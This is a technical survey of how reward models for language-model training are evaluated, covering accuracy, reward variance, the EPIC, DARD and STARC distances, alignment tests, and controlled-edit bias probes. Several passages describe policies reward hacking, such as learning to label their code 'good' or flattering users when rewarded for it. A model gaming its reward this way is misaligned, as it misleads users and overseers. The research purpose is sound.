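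Lai and colleagues then looked at the reasons behind the correct verdicts. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the kinder answer, but its reason is that the answer has bullet points. A policy trained on that judgment could learn to write bullet points. RRM-32B's reasons for its correct verdicts on RewardBench 2 failed to match a reference explanation 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

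Across the judges the researchers tested, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's performance. When they counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons also matched a reference explanation, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. But this result comes from a handful of judges, four of which the researchers had trained themselves, and one model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference explanations and did the matching. A developer can still use the easy part of the method, reading the reasons behind a sample of correct verdicts.

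*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a case where more accurate judges usually produced worse policies when used as rewards. The researchers trained some judges of creative writing to reason before answering and others to answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the immediate judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained on the immediate judge peaked at a rating of 961, while the policy trained on the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. An untrained reasoning judge with 60% accuracy produced a slightly better final policy (542) than the trained reasoning judge with 83% accuracy.

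The ratings came from a gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model that matched the votes of Reddit readers on 79% of held-out story pairs. It answers immediately too, which may favor judges that do the same, and the team trained the two kinds of judge differently. A smaller check with another gold judge was inconclusive. Even so, the large rise from 60% to 83% did not prevent the collapse.

### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

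Part of the explanation lies in how reinforcement learning uses scores. PPO and its relatives are policy-gradient methods, which favor answers that score above the policy's own average. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own adjustable weight on a logarithmic scale, the weight of answer y changes at the rate

π(y) · [r(y) − V]

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its score and V is the policy's average score on the prompt. If all the answers that the policy is likely to write get nearly the same score, the bracket is close to zero for each of them and the policy hardly moves.

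Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread by the reward variance, the average of [r(y) − V]² over the policy's answers. Ranking accuracy does not measure it. For example, scores of 0.503, 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500 in the right order are perfectly accurate but have a variance of about one millionth. The researchers prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward, whether true or learned, by a fixed amount. This minimum time is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes it ten times longer.

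Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, so comparing variances makes sense only after evaluators put the reward models on a common scale. The remaining differences reflect how well each model separates the policy's answers. A reward model can separate one policy's answers well but give almost identical scores to another's. This may partly explain the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found, although they did not test this.

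Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a small Pythia policy, varying how much of the preference data consisted of the policy's own answers. They made a sixth by compressing the gold reward model's scores, which kept the ranking perfect but reduced the variance.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on other models' answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
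| Learned only from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Learned half from the policy's answers | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Learned only from other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Gold scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

After one pass through the training prompts, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold score. Accuracy on other models' answers correlated at −0.51, and the average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, at 0.94. The squeezed gold model did worse than less accurate reward models, and early on even the ordinary gold model did worse than one of the learned ones. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, because one of only six reward models was included to be accurate and slow.

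Developers also care about more than how quickly the policy improves. In longer runs, the gold score leveled off sooner with the learned reward models and could start to fall. In a second experiment, with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in learned reward but not in gold reward, because it was inaccurate. High variance makes the policy change quickly, whether or not the change is an improvement. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so variance doesn't matter there and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

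### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, use the same rate formula to ask which scoring errors matter. Suppose the best answer to a prompt is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy starts by writing the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, so its average score is −0.62. The best answer's weight grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, while the mediocre answer's weight grows at 0.2 × 1.42, or about 0.28. The policy comes to write mostly the mediocre answer, and its average score approaches 0.8. Training then stalls because the best answer has become even rarer and its advantage is only 0.2.

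If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average drops to −0.98, the mediocre answer becomes less likely, and only the best answer becomes more likely. Training then reaches the best answer sooner than it would with the correct score. Shang and colleagues call this a beneficial error and prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

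Other errors are benign, meaning that they make almost no difference. If a poor answer gets a wrong score that is still below the policy's average, it generally won't become more common. An error on an answer that the policy almost never writes also has little effect, at least for a while. The proof requires the answer's starting probability to be exponentially smaller the longer training lasts, so an error that is benign in a short run may not stay benign in a long one. This dependence on training time is why the result is compatible with the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, in which a small error can make a rare answer common.

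Harmful errors include the familiar case of a bad answer with the highest score. A bad answer with a middling score can also do harm if the policy gives it often at the start of training. Fully maximizing the reward would eliminate that answer, but the policy can get stuck on it first, as it does on the mediocre answer above.

The proofs about stalling cover a single prompt and, unlike real language models, treat answers as unrelated to one another. But the effect also appeared when Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to obey two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, half credit for meeting either could lead it to learn only the easy one, while without half credit it could learn both. In other cases, the model learned both quickly with half credit and failed without it.

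Their harm-aware accuracy is a test based on the theory. It counts a comparison as correct if ordinary accuracy does, or if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average on that prompt. Suppose the average is 5 and the reward model gives the preferred answer 3 and the rejected answer 4. The ranking is wrong, but training is unlikely to favor either answer, so harm-aware accuracy ignores the error. Evaluators have to sample from the policy to estimate the average, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

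Shang and colleagues trained four small policies on each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and scored the results with a gold reward model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version reached a correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

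Harm-aware accuracy is also easy to inflate. If the test answers are much worse than the policy's own answers, every rejected answer may fall below the average, in which case the reward model scores 100% no matter how badly it ranks the test answers. Developers who use this measure should also report ordinary accuracy and draw the test answers from the policy.

### Whether accuracy is necessary

Not every possible reward model has to be accurate to train a model well, although Malik and colleagues answer doubts about accuracy by calling it necessary but not sufficient. Razin and colleagues construct a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, yet a model trained with it improves quickly because one good answer scores far higher than anything else. Some errors also improve training even though they lower accuracy.

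Agreement works better as a rule of thumb for real reward models. An error is beneficial only if it affects a mediocre answer that the policy writes more often than the best answer, and if the reward model still scores the best answer highly. Ordinary training on preference pairs does not direct errors toward such answers, so a reward model with low accuracy has probably made many harmful errors as well. The weakest of Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models tended to produce weaker policies.

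Beneficial errors are also specific to one policy and one use. If a developer uses the reward model from the example above for best-of-N, it may select an answer worth −1 over the one worth 0.8 whenever the batch lacks the best answer. The scores helped a particular training run but did not match what the designers wanted, so someone deciding whether the reward model matches intent should still count them as errors, even if the resulting policy is excellent.

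Before acting on a low agreement score, a developer should look at the reward model's errors. A short trial run may be reasonable if most of the errors involve answers that the policy rarely writes or that score below its average, but not if bad answers outscore the best ones.

### What to report before training

Because so much depends on the policy, the most useful measurements use pairs of answers that the policy about to be trained gives to prompts from the planned training set. People label the pairs, or a program does when the answers can be checked automatically. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on examples from the training set predicted results markedly better than accuracy on RewardBench 2. Wen and colleagues got a weaker result. They sampled test answers from four models, and answers from the model they were optimizing gave the highest correlation for PPO (0.65) but the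 lowest for best-of-N. The differences were close to the margin of error. Accuracy is usually lower on pairs from a single policy because its answers resemble each other. No learned reward model in the table above exceeded 66%.

Developers can compute the reward variance from the same samples without further labeling. They score several answers to each prompt with each candidate reward model, put the scores on a common scale, and report the variance for each prompt, because an average can hide many prompts on which the scores barely differ. There is no published threshold for sufficient variance, so the measure is mainly useful for comparing candidates of similar accuracy.

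A small best-of-N trial tests the answers the reward model scores highest, which ordinary accuracy underweights. For a few hundred prompts, the developer uses the reward model to pick the best of 4 answers and the best of 16, and has independent judges compare these blind with answers picked at random. If the best-of-16 answers are no better than the best-of-4 answers, the reward model is probably misranking the answers it scores highest.

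Passing a best-of-N trial is weaker evidence than failing one. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well in best-of-N, but the policy quickly got worse when trained with PPO on two of them. Best-of-16 stays close to the starting policy and can only choose among answers the policy already writes. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that evaluators therefore have to keep checking the reward on the answers that appear during training.

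*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes such a check. The reward was a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. All 25,600 of the policy's answers in each run were also checked against an answer key that the judge never saw. The average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign of reward hacking. Most products have no answer key, so their developers would need people to label a fresh sample of answers at intervals during the run.

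## Measuring the distance between a learned and an intended reward

Training a policy on every candidate reward model is slow, and even a well-behaved policy is weak evidence that the reward was right. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which users like outcome A best, then B, then C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on that reward produces A and looks perfect. If A is unavailable after release, the policy produces C, the outcome users like least.

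Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the learned reward directly with the intended one. They use this comparison to derive a limit on regret, which is how much intended reward is lost by optimizing the learned reward instead. The comparison requires the intended reward in a form that a computer can evaluate. In a simulation, researchers can write that reward by hand and check whether a learning method recovers it. Most of the evidence below comes from simulations.

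### Different numbers, same behavior

The theory treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the system is in some state s, such as a robot's position, takes an action a, and arrives in a next state s′. The reward function R assigns a number to each transition. The goal is to find a policy that maximizes the total reward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (say, 0.95) for every step of delay.

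Potential shaping changes the reward without changing the best policy. It assigns each state any number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every transition from s to s′. For example, suppose a robot walks from a hallway through a doorway to a goal and earns 1 on arrival. If the doorway has a potential of 5, everything else has 0, and there is no discounting (γ = 1), then entering the doorway earns 5, going on to the goal earns 1 − 5 = −4, and turning back earns −5. The trip still totals 1, and pacing in and out of the doorway still totals 0. For a chatbot that answers once, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, so shaping only adds an amount that depends on the prompt, which preference data leave undetermined.

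Raw numerical difference is therefore a poor measure of the distance between rewards. The robot's two rewards differ by 5 on some steps but lead to the same behavior, and multiplying a reward by 100 also leaves behavior unchanged. But a reward that gives 0.01 for reaching the goal and one that gives -0.01 differ by only 0.02 and lead to opposite behavior.

### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

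Gleave and colleagues call their measure the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It starts by putting both rewards into a standard form (canonicalizing them), which removes any shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers every reward for leaving s by the same amount, and subtracting the average of those rewards cancels the change. The term for s′ cancels changes to the potential of s′ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

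Evaluators then choose a coverage distribution, a collection of transitions on which to compare the rewards, and compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over it. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying a reward by 100 has no effect. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, 0.9 gives about 0.22, 0 gives 0.71 and −1 gives 1.

Such a distance can catch errors that ranking accuracy misses. In the previous section's example, four answers were worth 10, 2, 1 and 0, and two reward models each ranked five of the six pairs correctly. Suppose each model gives the correct scores but swaps two of them. With a single prompt, canonicalizing means subtracting the average score. The model that swaps the bottom two scores then has a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward and a distance of 0.09, while the model that swaps the top two has a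 correlation of −0.02 and a distance of 0.71.

The regret bound for EPIC is

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K measures coverage: neither the policy that is best for the true reward nor the one that is best for the learned reward may make any transition more than K times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution. If one of these policies makes a transition that the coverage distribution omits, no finite K exists and the bound does not apply.

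The bound is loose. Suppose the true reward has size 1 and stays between −1 and 1, with γ = 0.95. Discounted totals then lie between −20 and 20, so no policy can lose more than 40. Even with K = 1, the best possible case, a distance of 0.22 gives a limit of about 72, which is higher than that maximum. To guarantee a loss of at most 4, evaluators would need a distance of 0.0125, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9997. In practice, EPIC is more useful for ranking rewards than for certifying one.

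Gleave and colleagues tested the EPIC distance in a simulated maze, where a point has to get around a wall to a goal. They compared rewards on transitions collected by random actions, by an expert policy, and by a mixture of both. They designed one of the rewards, Mirage, to match the true reward everywhere except near a remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal.

| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | True return after training |
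|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The distances separated the good learned rewards from the bad one, and they also predicted results in a second maze with the wall moved. With random or expert coverage, however, Mirage measured closer to the true reward than any learned reward did, even though the policy trained on it had the lowest return in the table. Only the mixture visited the remote spot often enough to reveal the problem. Auditing a reward model on ordinary answers has the same weakness as expert coverage, because a good policy may never write the answers that would expose a flaw.

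### DARD: avoid impossible transitions

EPIC draws its random states independently, so its standard form depends on rewards for transitions that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. This is deliberate, because a transition that is impossible in one environment might be possible in another. But a learned reward hasn't been trained on such transitions, so its scores for them are close to arbitrary.

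In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) replaced the random next states with ones drawn from a model of the environment. Their measure, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), averages the rewards over transitions the system could really make from s and from s′. The correlation step is unchanged.

In a simulated task where a robot arm reaches for a target, a policy trained on a reward learned from labels had a true return of 82.3, as high as that of a policy trained on the true reward. A policy trained on a reward learned from preferences had a true return of 32.8. With coverage from random actions, EPIC rated the preference-based reward as slightly closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.165, against 0.182 for the label-based reward). DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference-based reward and 0.050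 for the label-based one. DARD also worked with a learned model of the environment in place of the simulator.

One drawback of DARD is that it assumes the environment will behave the same way after release. It also does poorly when neighboring steps all earn nearly the same reward, because it then compares mostly noise. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a bound on regret.

### STARC: bounds in both directions

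A small distance should guarantee low regret, and a large distance should mean that regret can be high. Otherwise evaluators will reject sound rewards. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove that EPIC fails the second requirement, because two rewards can rank all policies identically in every environment and still have a nonzero distance between them.

They also object to how EPIC's bound measures regret. The bound is proportional to the size of the reward's numbers, which can be large even when every policy earns almost the same total. A policy could then lose nearly everything there was to gain, and the loss would still look small by comparison. They instead divide regret by the range between the best and worst totals that any policy can achieve.

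STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances with a more thorough first step. Besides shaping, it removes differences in how a reward is spread over chance outcomes. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, paying 10 for one and 0 for the other is worth the same as paying 5 for both. One way to do this, called VAL, fixes some policy (random actions will do), computes the total V(s) that it expects to earn from each state, and replaces the reward with

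E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

averaged over the next states that the action can lead to. Evaluators then divide each reward by its size and measure the distance d between the results.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the learned reward rates policy 2 at least as highly as policy 1, switching from policy 1 to policy 2 loses at most U · range · d in true reward, where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant. They also prove that for some such pair of policies, the loss is at least L · range · d, where L is another positive constant. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only by bounded factors, so there is little room for a fundamentally better one. The constants depend on the environment, so a distance small enough to be safe in one task may not be in another.

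To compare the three methods, the team generated small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and 49,152 pairs of reward functions. For each pair they computed the distances and the regret between the two optimal policies.

| Method | What it removes before comparing | Proven bounds on regret | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping and scale | Upper, relative to the reward's size | 0.778 |
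| DARD | Shaping and scale, using the environment's dynamics | None | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL | Shaping, scale and spread over chance outcomes | Upper and lower, relative to the range | 0.856 |

Measuring size and distance by absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's figure to 0.873. VAL beat EPIC's standard form in 40 of the 42 ways of measuring the team tried. However, the test used random rewards, whereas learned rewards tend to have systematic errors, and its environments were small enough to compute everything exactly.

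Estimates are much rougher in larger tasks. In the robot-arm simulation, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped copy. The distance should have been 0, but the sampled estimate was 0.90. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite of the true reward. These estimates put the three rewards in the right order, but they were too rough to set a pass mark.

### A short exam for a policy

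Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, ask for less than a distance. They want something like a driving test, a fixed set of questions that any system can take and that separates aligned systems from misaligned ones. A policy π is ε-aligned if

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

where V*(s) is the most true reward that any policy can expect from s onward, and V^π(s) is what π can expect. The condition has to hold in every state, so good average behavior is not enough. The test's false positive rate is the chance that a policy outside this limit passes, and its false negative rate is the chance that a policy within it fails. The aim is to find the shortest test that keeps both rates below chosen levels.

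The test is exact when ε = 0 and there are no false positives. Brown and colleagues prove that exact tests exist if the system is rational, meaning it always takes an action that is best under its own reward, and both its reward and the tester's are weighted sums of the same k features. The number of questions depends on what the tester may ask for.

| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed for an exact test |
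|---|---|
| The weights themselves | 1 |
| Rewards in chosen states | At most k |
| Expected totals for chosen states and actions | At most k(d + 1), where d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to |
| Preferences between two courses of action | Often few, since each one rules out a region of possible weights |
| Actions only | No finite number is enough |

Preference questions are the closest to ordinary reward-model testing. For example, suppose the reward is p · (correct points) + w · (hundreds of words), and the designers intend p = 3 and w = −1. A prompt has three possible answers: an empty one, one with 1 point in 100 words, and one with 2 points in 500 words. Their intended rewards are 0, 2 and 1, so the 100-word answer is best.

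The tester asks whether the system prefers the middle answer to the empty one. A yes means that p + w > 0. The tester then asks whether it prefers the middle answer to the long one. A yes means that p + w > 2p + 5w, or p < −4w. If the system says yes to both, w is negative and a correct point is worth between 1 and 4 times the penalty for 100 words. The middle answer is best under exactly the rewards in that region. Also asking whether the system penalizes length would add no information.

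A second prompt offers a choice between 1 point in 100 words and 2 points in 300 words. The designers prefer the longer answer, which scores 3 against 2, and a system agrees only if p > −2w. This shrinks the acceptable region to ratios between 2 and 4 and makes the first question redundant, so two questions still suffice for both prompts. Brown and colleagues remove redundant questions automatically. In a small grid where a robot must reach a goal without stepping into water, two preference questions were enough for an exact test.

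In a driving simulation, researchers had to estimate the tester's reward from preferences. With simulated testers, one of the tests that reached perfect accuracy used six questions chosen from 100. In a pilot with the researchers' own preferences, the best accuracy was 72%. The researchers had labeled a reward as aligned if the route it produced looked reasonable, so some of those labels may be wrong. Dropping questions whose two options were nearly equal in value reduced false negatives at first, but dropping more caused the test to accept misaligned rewards.

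When the tester sees only actions, a misaligned policy can pass by luck. If it chooses wrongly 1% of the time, it has a 37% chance of passing a 100-question test. Brown and colleagues designed three ways of picking informative states for such tests. Tests built in any of these ways always pass an aligned policy, but they can also pass a misaligned one.

### Which assumptions hold for language models

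Measuring this distance directly requires a known true reward, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing learned rewards with one another and trusting the largest cluster, but reward models trained on similar labels can share the same errors. A better substitute for the true reward is a carefully built gold reward model. The developer must first establish that the gold model lies within some distance e of the true reward. A candidate's distance from the true reward is then at most e plus its distance from the gold model.

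Shared features are no easier to obtain. A fitted reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of internal features, often several thousand, but the network learned these features in training, and nobody can write the designers' intent in terms of them. Suppose the reward in the example above also added 10 for flattery. If none of the test answers contained flattery, the system would pass the exact test and then flatter every user.

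Language models also aren't rational in this sense. Even the ideal policy under the KL-penalized objective sometimes writes inferior answers. Real training doesn't reach that ideal. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* reports that PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, gained much less reward than was possible at the same KL divergence, while best-of-N came close to the limit. STARC's upper bound still holds, since it covers any two policies and not only optimal ones. But all three distances ignore scale. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient β, so two rewards at distance zero can produce quite different policies.

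The most serious difficulty is poor coverage by the test data, because optimization moves the policy toward answers that were rare in that data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough expected error on the test data guarantees low worst-case regret, but no fixed error level is low enough for every data distribution. They find similar problems when a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, as in language-model training. A later section covers a related proof about distances computed on a fixed test set.

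Recent work has adapted this idea to language models by starting from answers that the reference policy writes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives an exact formula for the true reward that an ideally trained policy would earn. Evaluators sample answers from the reference policy, weight each one by exp(learned score/β), and average their true rewards with those weights. Suppose again that there are four answers worth 10, 2, 1 and 0, that the reference policy writes each equally often, and that β = 5. The average true reward before training is 3.25. Training on the reward model that swaps the bottom two scores would raise it to 7.0, while training on the one that swaps the top two would lower it to 2.8.

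A developer can run this calculation before training by using a gold reward model or expert grades in place of the true reward. In the paper's experiments with learned rewards, fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt typically gave a stable estimate. Small values of β needed more because a few high-scoring answers then dominate the average.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a guarantee that needs only a correlation. Let r be the correlation between learned and true reward over the reference policy's behavior, and measure gains in standard deviations. Then

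true gain ≥ (learned gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ²) / r

where χ² is a measure, like KL divergence, of how far the new policy has moved. The term √(1 − r²) sets the price of moving, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same correlation assumption.

For best-of-N on a single prompt, χ² is N²/(2N − 1) − 1. If r = 0.9 and the learned scores follow a bell curve, best-of-16 raises the learned score by 1.77 standard deviations and the penalty is 1.17, so the true reward is guaranteed to rise by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. At N = 64, the learned gain is 2.34 and the penalty is 2.44, so the true reward is no longer guaranteed to rise. With r = 0.6, that guarantee is lost by N = 16.

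## Testing for known biases with controlled edits

The distances in the previous section require the full intended reward, which nobody can write down for language. Designers can usually state parts of it, though, such as that an answer should not score higher because it repeats itself or flatters the user. Evaluators can test a statement like this by editing answers to change only the relevant feature, then comparing the scores before and after.

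### Running the test

Evaluators collect prompts typical of the product, each with a good answer and a bad one, and choose a feature that should not affect the score, such as flattery. They then make a second version of each answer that differs only in that feature. A program can make mechanical edits, such as adding bold text, but changing the tone usually requires a language model.

The basic result is the mean score change, the average of r(x, edited answer) − r(x, original answer). It means little on its own because reward models use different scales. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that right answers on RewardBench 2 beat wrong ones by an average of 10.7 points under Skywork's Qwen3-8B reward model, but by only 2.8 points under a Llama-based one from the Allen Institute for AI. If flattery adds 1 point, that equals about a tenth of the average gap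 between right and wrong answers for Skywork's model and more than a third for the Allen Institute's.

The mean change in score can also hide effects that cancel out. If flattery adds 2 points to half the answers and takes 2 from the rest, the mean change is zero. So evaluators also count flips, which are cases where adding the feature to only the bad answer makes it outscore the good one. If the good answer scores 3 and the bad one 1, flattery must add more than 2 points to cause a flip.

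A bias can matter even when its flip rate is low, because a policy also chooses among answers of about equal quality, where quality does not offset the feature's effect on the score. Training can then make answers with the feature much more probable, even if their advantage in score is small.

A reward model that gave every answer the same score would pass all of these tests, so evaluators also need edits that should change the score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make such edits for training data. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The paper also creates pairs that should tie by matching two answers with an unrelated question that neither addresses. Evaluators can use both methods to test a reward model.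 It should score an answer clearly lower after an edit makes it less accurate, and give two answers about the same score when neither addresses the question.

### Why correlation misleads

When scores rise with a feature in existing, unedited answers, the reward model may be rewarding something else that accompanies the feature. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted the scores of 4,000 answers against their lengths, found a strong correlation and concluded that the reward model was biased toward long answers. But longer answers may also be more complete, in which case a reward model that rewarded only completeness would produce the same plot.

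The correlation between length and score can even have the opposite sign from the effect of making an answer longer. Scores from the Allen Institute's model on RewardBench 2 have a correlation of 0.37 with length. Yet when Fein and colleagues lengthened correct answers to math questions, the same model scored them above wrong answers only 56% of the time, down from 81%. Pooling answers to many prompts makes the correlation more misleading, because some questions call for long answers and scores are not comparable across prompts.

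### When the edit changes too much

Edited pairs avoid this problem only if the edit changes nothing else, and language models tend to make other changes too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *RATE* with a feature that should be irrelevant, whether a movie review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these reviews to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos. The reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be mistaken for a bias against opening vowels.

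To correct for this, the researchers rewrite the review twice. GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, both free of typos, gives an effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos to the vowel reviews, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it.

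The difference matters for real biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer forum, each with GPT-4o's rewrite to a different length, its rewrite back, and the scores for all three versions. The longer version scores 0.019 higher on average when originals are compared with first rewrites, but only 0.002 higher when the two rewrites are compared. Eight answers are too few to measure a bias, but most of the apparent preference for length in this sample came from GPT-4o tidying up the forum posts. The researchers suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such confounding.

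Rewriting twice works if the editor makes the same incidental changes in both directions and if those changes affect the score independently of the feature. An editor that adds examples whenever it lengthens an answer and cuts them whenever it shortens one breaks the first condition, so someone has to read a sample of the pairs. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, rewriting from negative to positive sentiment and back turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about clothes that are "annoyingly the same size".

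Even very small edits can have side effects. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) swapped one pronoun in each sentence, but in 34 of 240 pairs the switch to "they" also changed "was" to "were".

### Whether the feature is really unwanted

Calling a feature irrelevant is a claim about what the designers want, and that claim may be too simple. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) checked such claims against human choices in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They took 100 questions for each of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness) and used the double rewrite to make pairs. Three people, four reward models and three language-model judges evaluated each pair.

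The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time. This bias is less severe than it looks, because people liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. Disagreement was much higher for jargon and vagueness, at more than 50%. The models preferred longer answers 60.1% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from no preference with only 100 questions.

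Human choices are also an imperfect standard. People picked the sycophantic answer about half the time, and the reward models picked it about as often. The language-model judges picked it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. If the designers want no sycophancy at all, a reward model that matches people still falls short, so they have to decide whether it should match human choices or follow their own rule.

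How much a reward model should favor a trait such as length can also vary by prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a result in which two corrections for length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

### Twenty-eight edits to RewardBench

A benchmark score can depend on features of the test answers that nobody meant to test. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 edits to the first RewardBench and tested ten of its top reward models from December 2024. Most of the edits change both answers in a pair in the same way, so any loss of style affects both and the ranking should not change.

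The table shows how often two of the ten models chose the right answer before and after some of the edits. Skywork-Reward is a fitted reward model with 8 billion parameters, and Skywork-Critic is a language-model judge with 70 billion.

| Edit | Skywork-Reward (%) | Skywork-Critic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Put ten quotation marks on each side of every text | 91 → 92 | 95 → 95 |
| Replace a random character in 30% of words | 91 → 85 | 92 → 89 |
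| Paraphrase everything | 91 → 75 | 92 → 82 |
| Use look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 92 → 59 |
| Swap the format of right and wrong math answers | 95 → 73 | 97 → 83 |
| Add the comment "bad" to every line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 99 → 99 |
| Add "bad" to the right program and "good" to the wrong one | 93 → 22 | 99 → 42 |
| Append the wrong program to the right one, and vice versa, where it never runs | 93 → 15 | 99 → 49 |

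The math result reflects a flaw in RewardBench. Every correct solution in its math set put the final result in a box, and every wrong one put it under a heading, so part of the original 95% came from recognizing the format. The edits also changed the ranking of reward models. The fitted reward model with the best original accuracy no longer ranked first after 18 of the 28 edits.

Some of these failures matter more for training than others. A policy rarely writes English words with letters from other alphabets, but it could easily learn to label its own code "good". A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand, so some of Skywork-Reward's 16-point drop may reflect changes in meaning.

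Accuracy also understates how many rankings change. A fall from 91% to 75% means that at least 16% of pairs flipped, and possibly more, because some wrong rankings become right. An evaluator looking only for drops would also miss instability that raises accuracy. Another of the ten, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, improved from 71% to 83% when the researchers appended empty phrases such as "and true is true" to every text.

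Some evidence suggests that training can make a reward model less sensitive to irrelevant edits and improve the answers it selects. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On difficult chat questions, this reduced the average accuracy lost to edits from 16.6 percentage points to 8.7, even though most of the edits were not paraphrases. When they used the model to select answers, a Llama 3 judge preferred those answers to the ones an ordinary reward model selected in up to 59% of comparisons.

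### Biases that persist in newer reward models

Fein and colleagues ran more targeted tests on an older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, and on four recent ones, including the leader on RewardBench 2. To test for length bias, they compared a wrong answer to a math question with a correct answer of about 170 words, then with a version of the correct answer expanded to about 480 words. For overconfidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer. For sycophancy, they added the user's wrong guess to the prompt, using only questions that the reward model had got right without it.

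| Reward model | Chooses correct answer, short → long (%) | Accuracy lost when the correct answer sounds unsure (points) | Sides with the user's wrong guess (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
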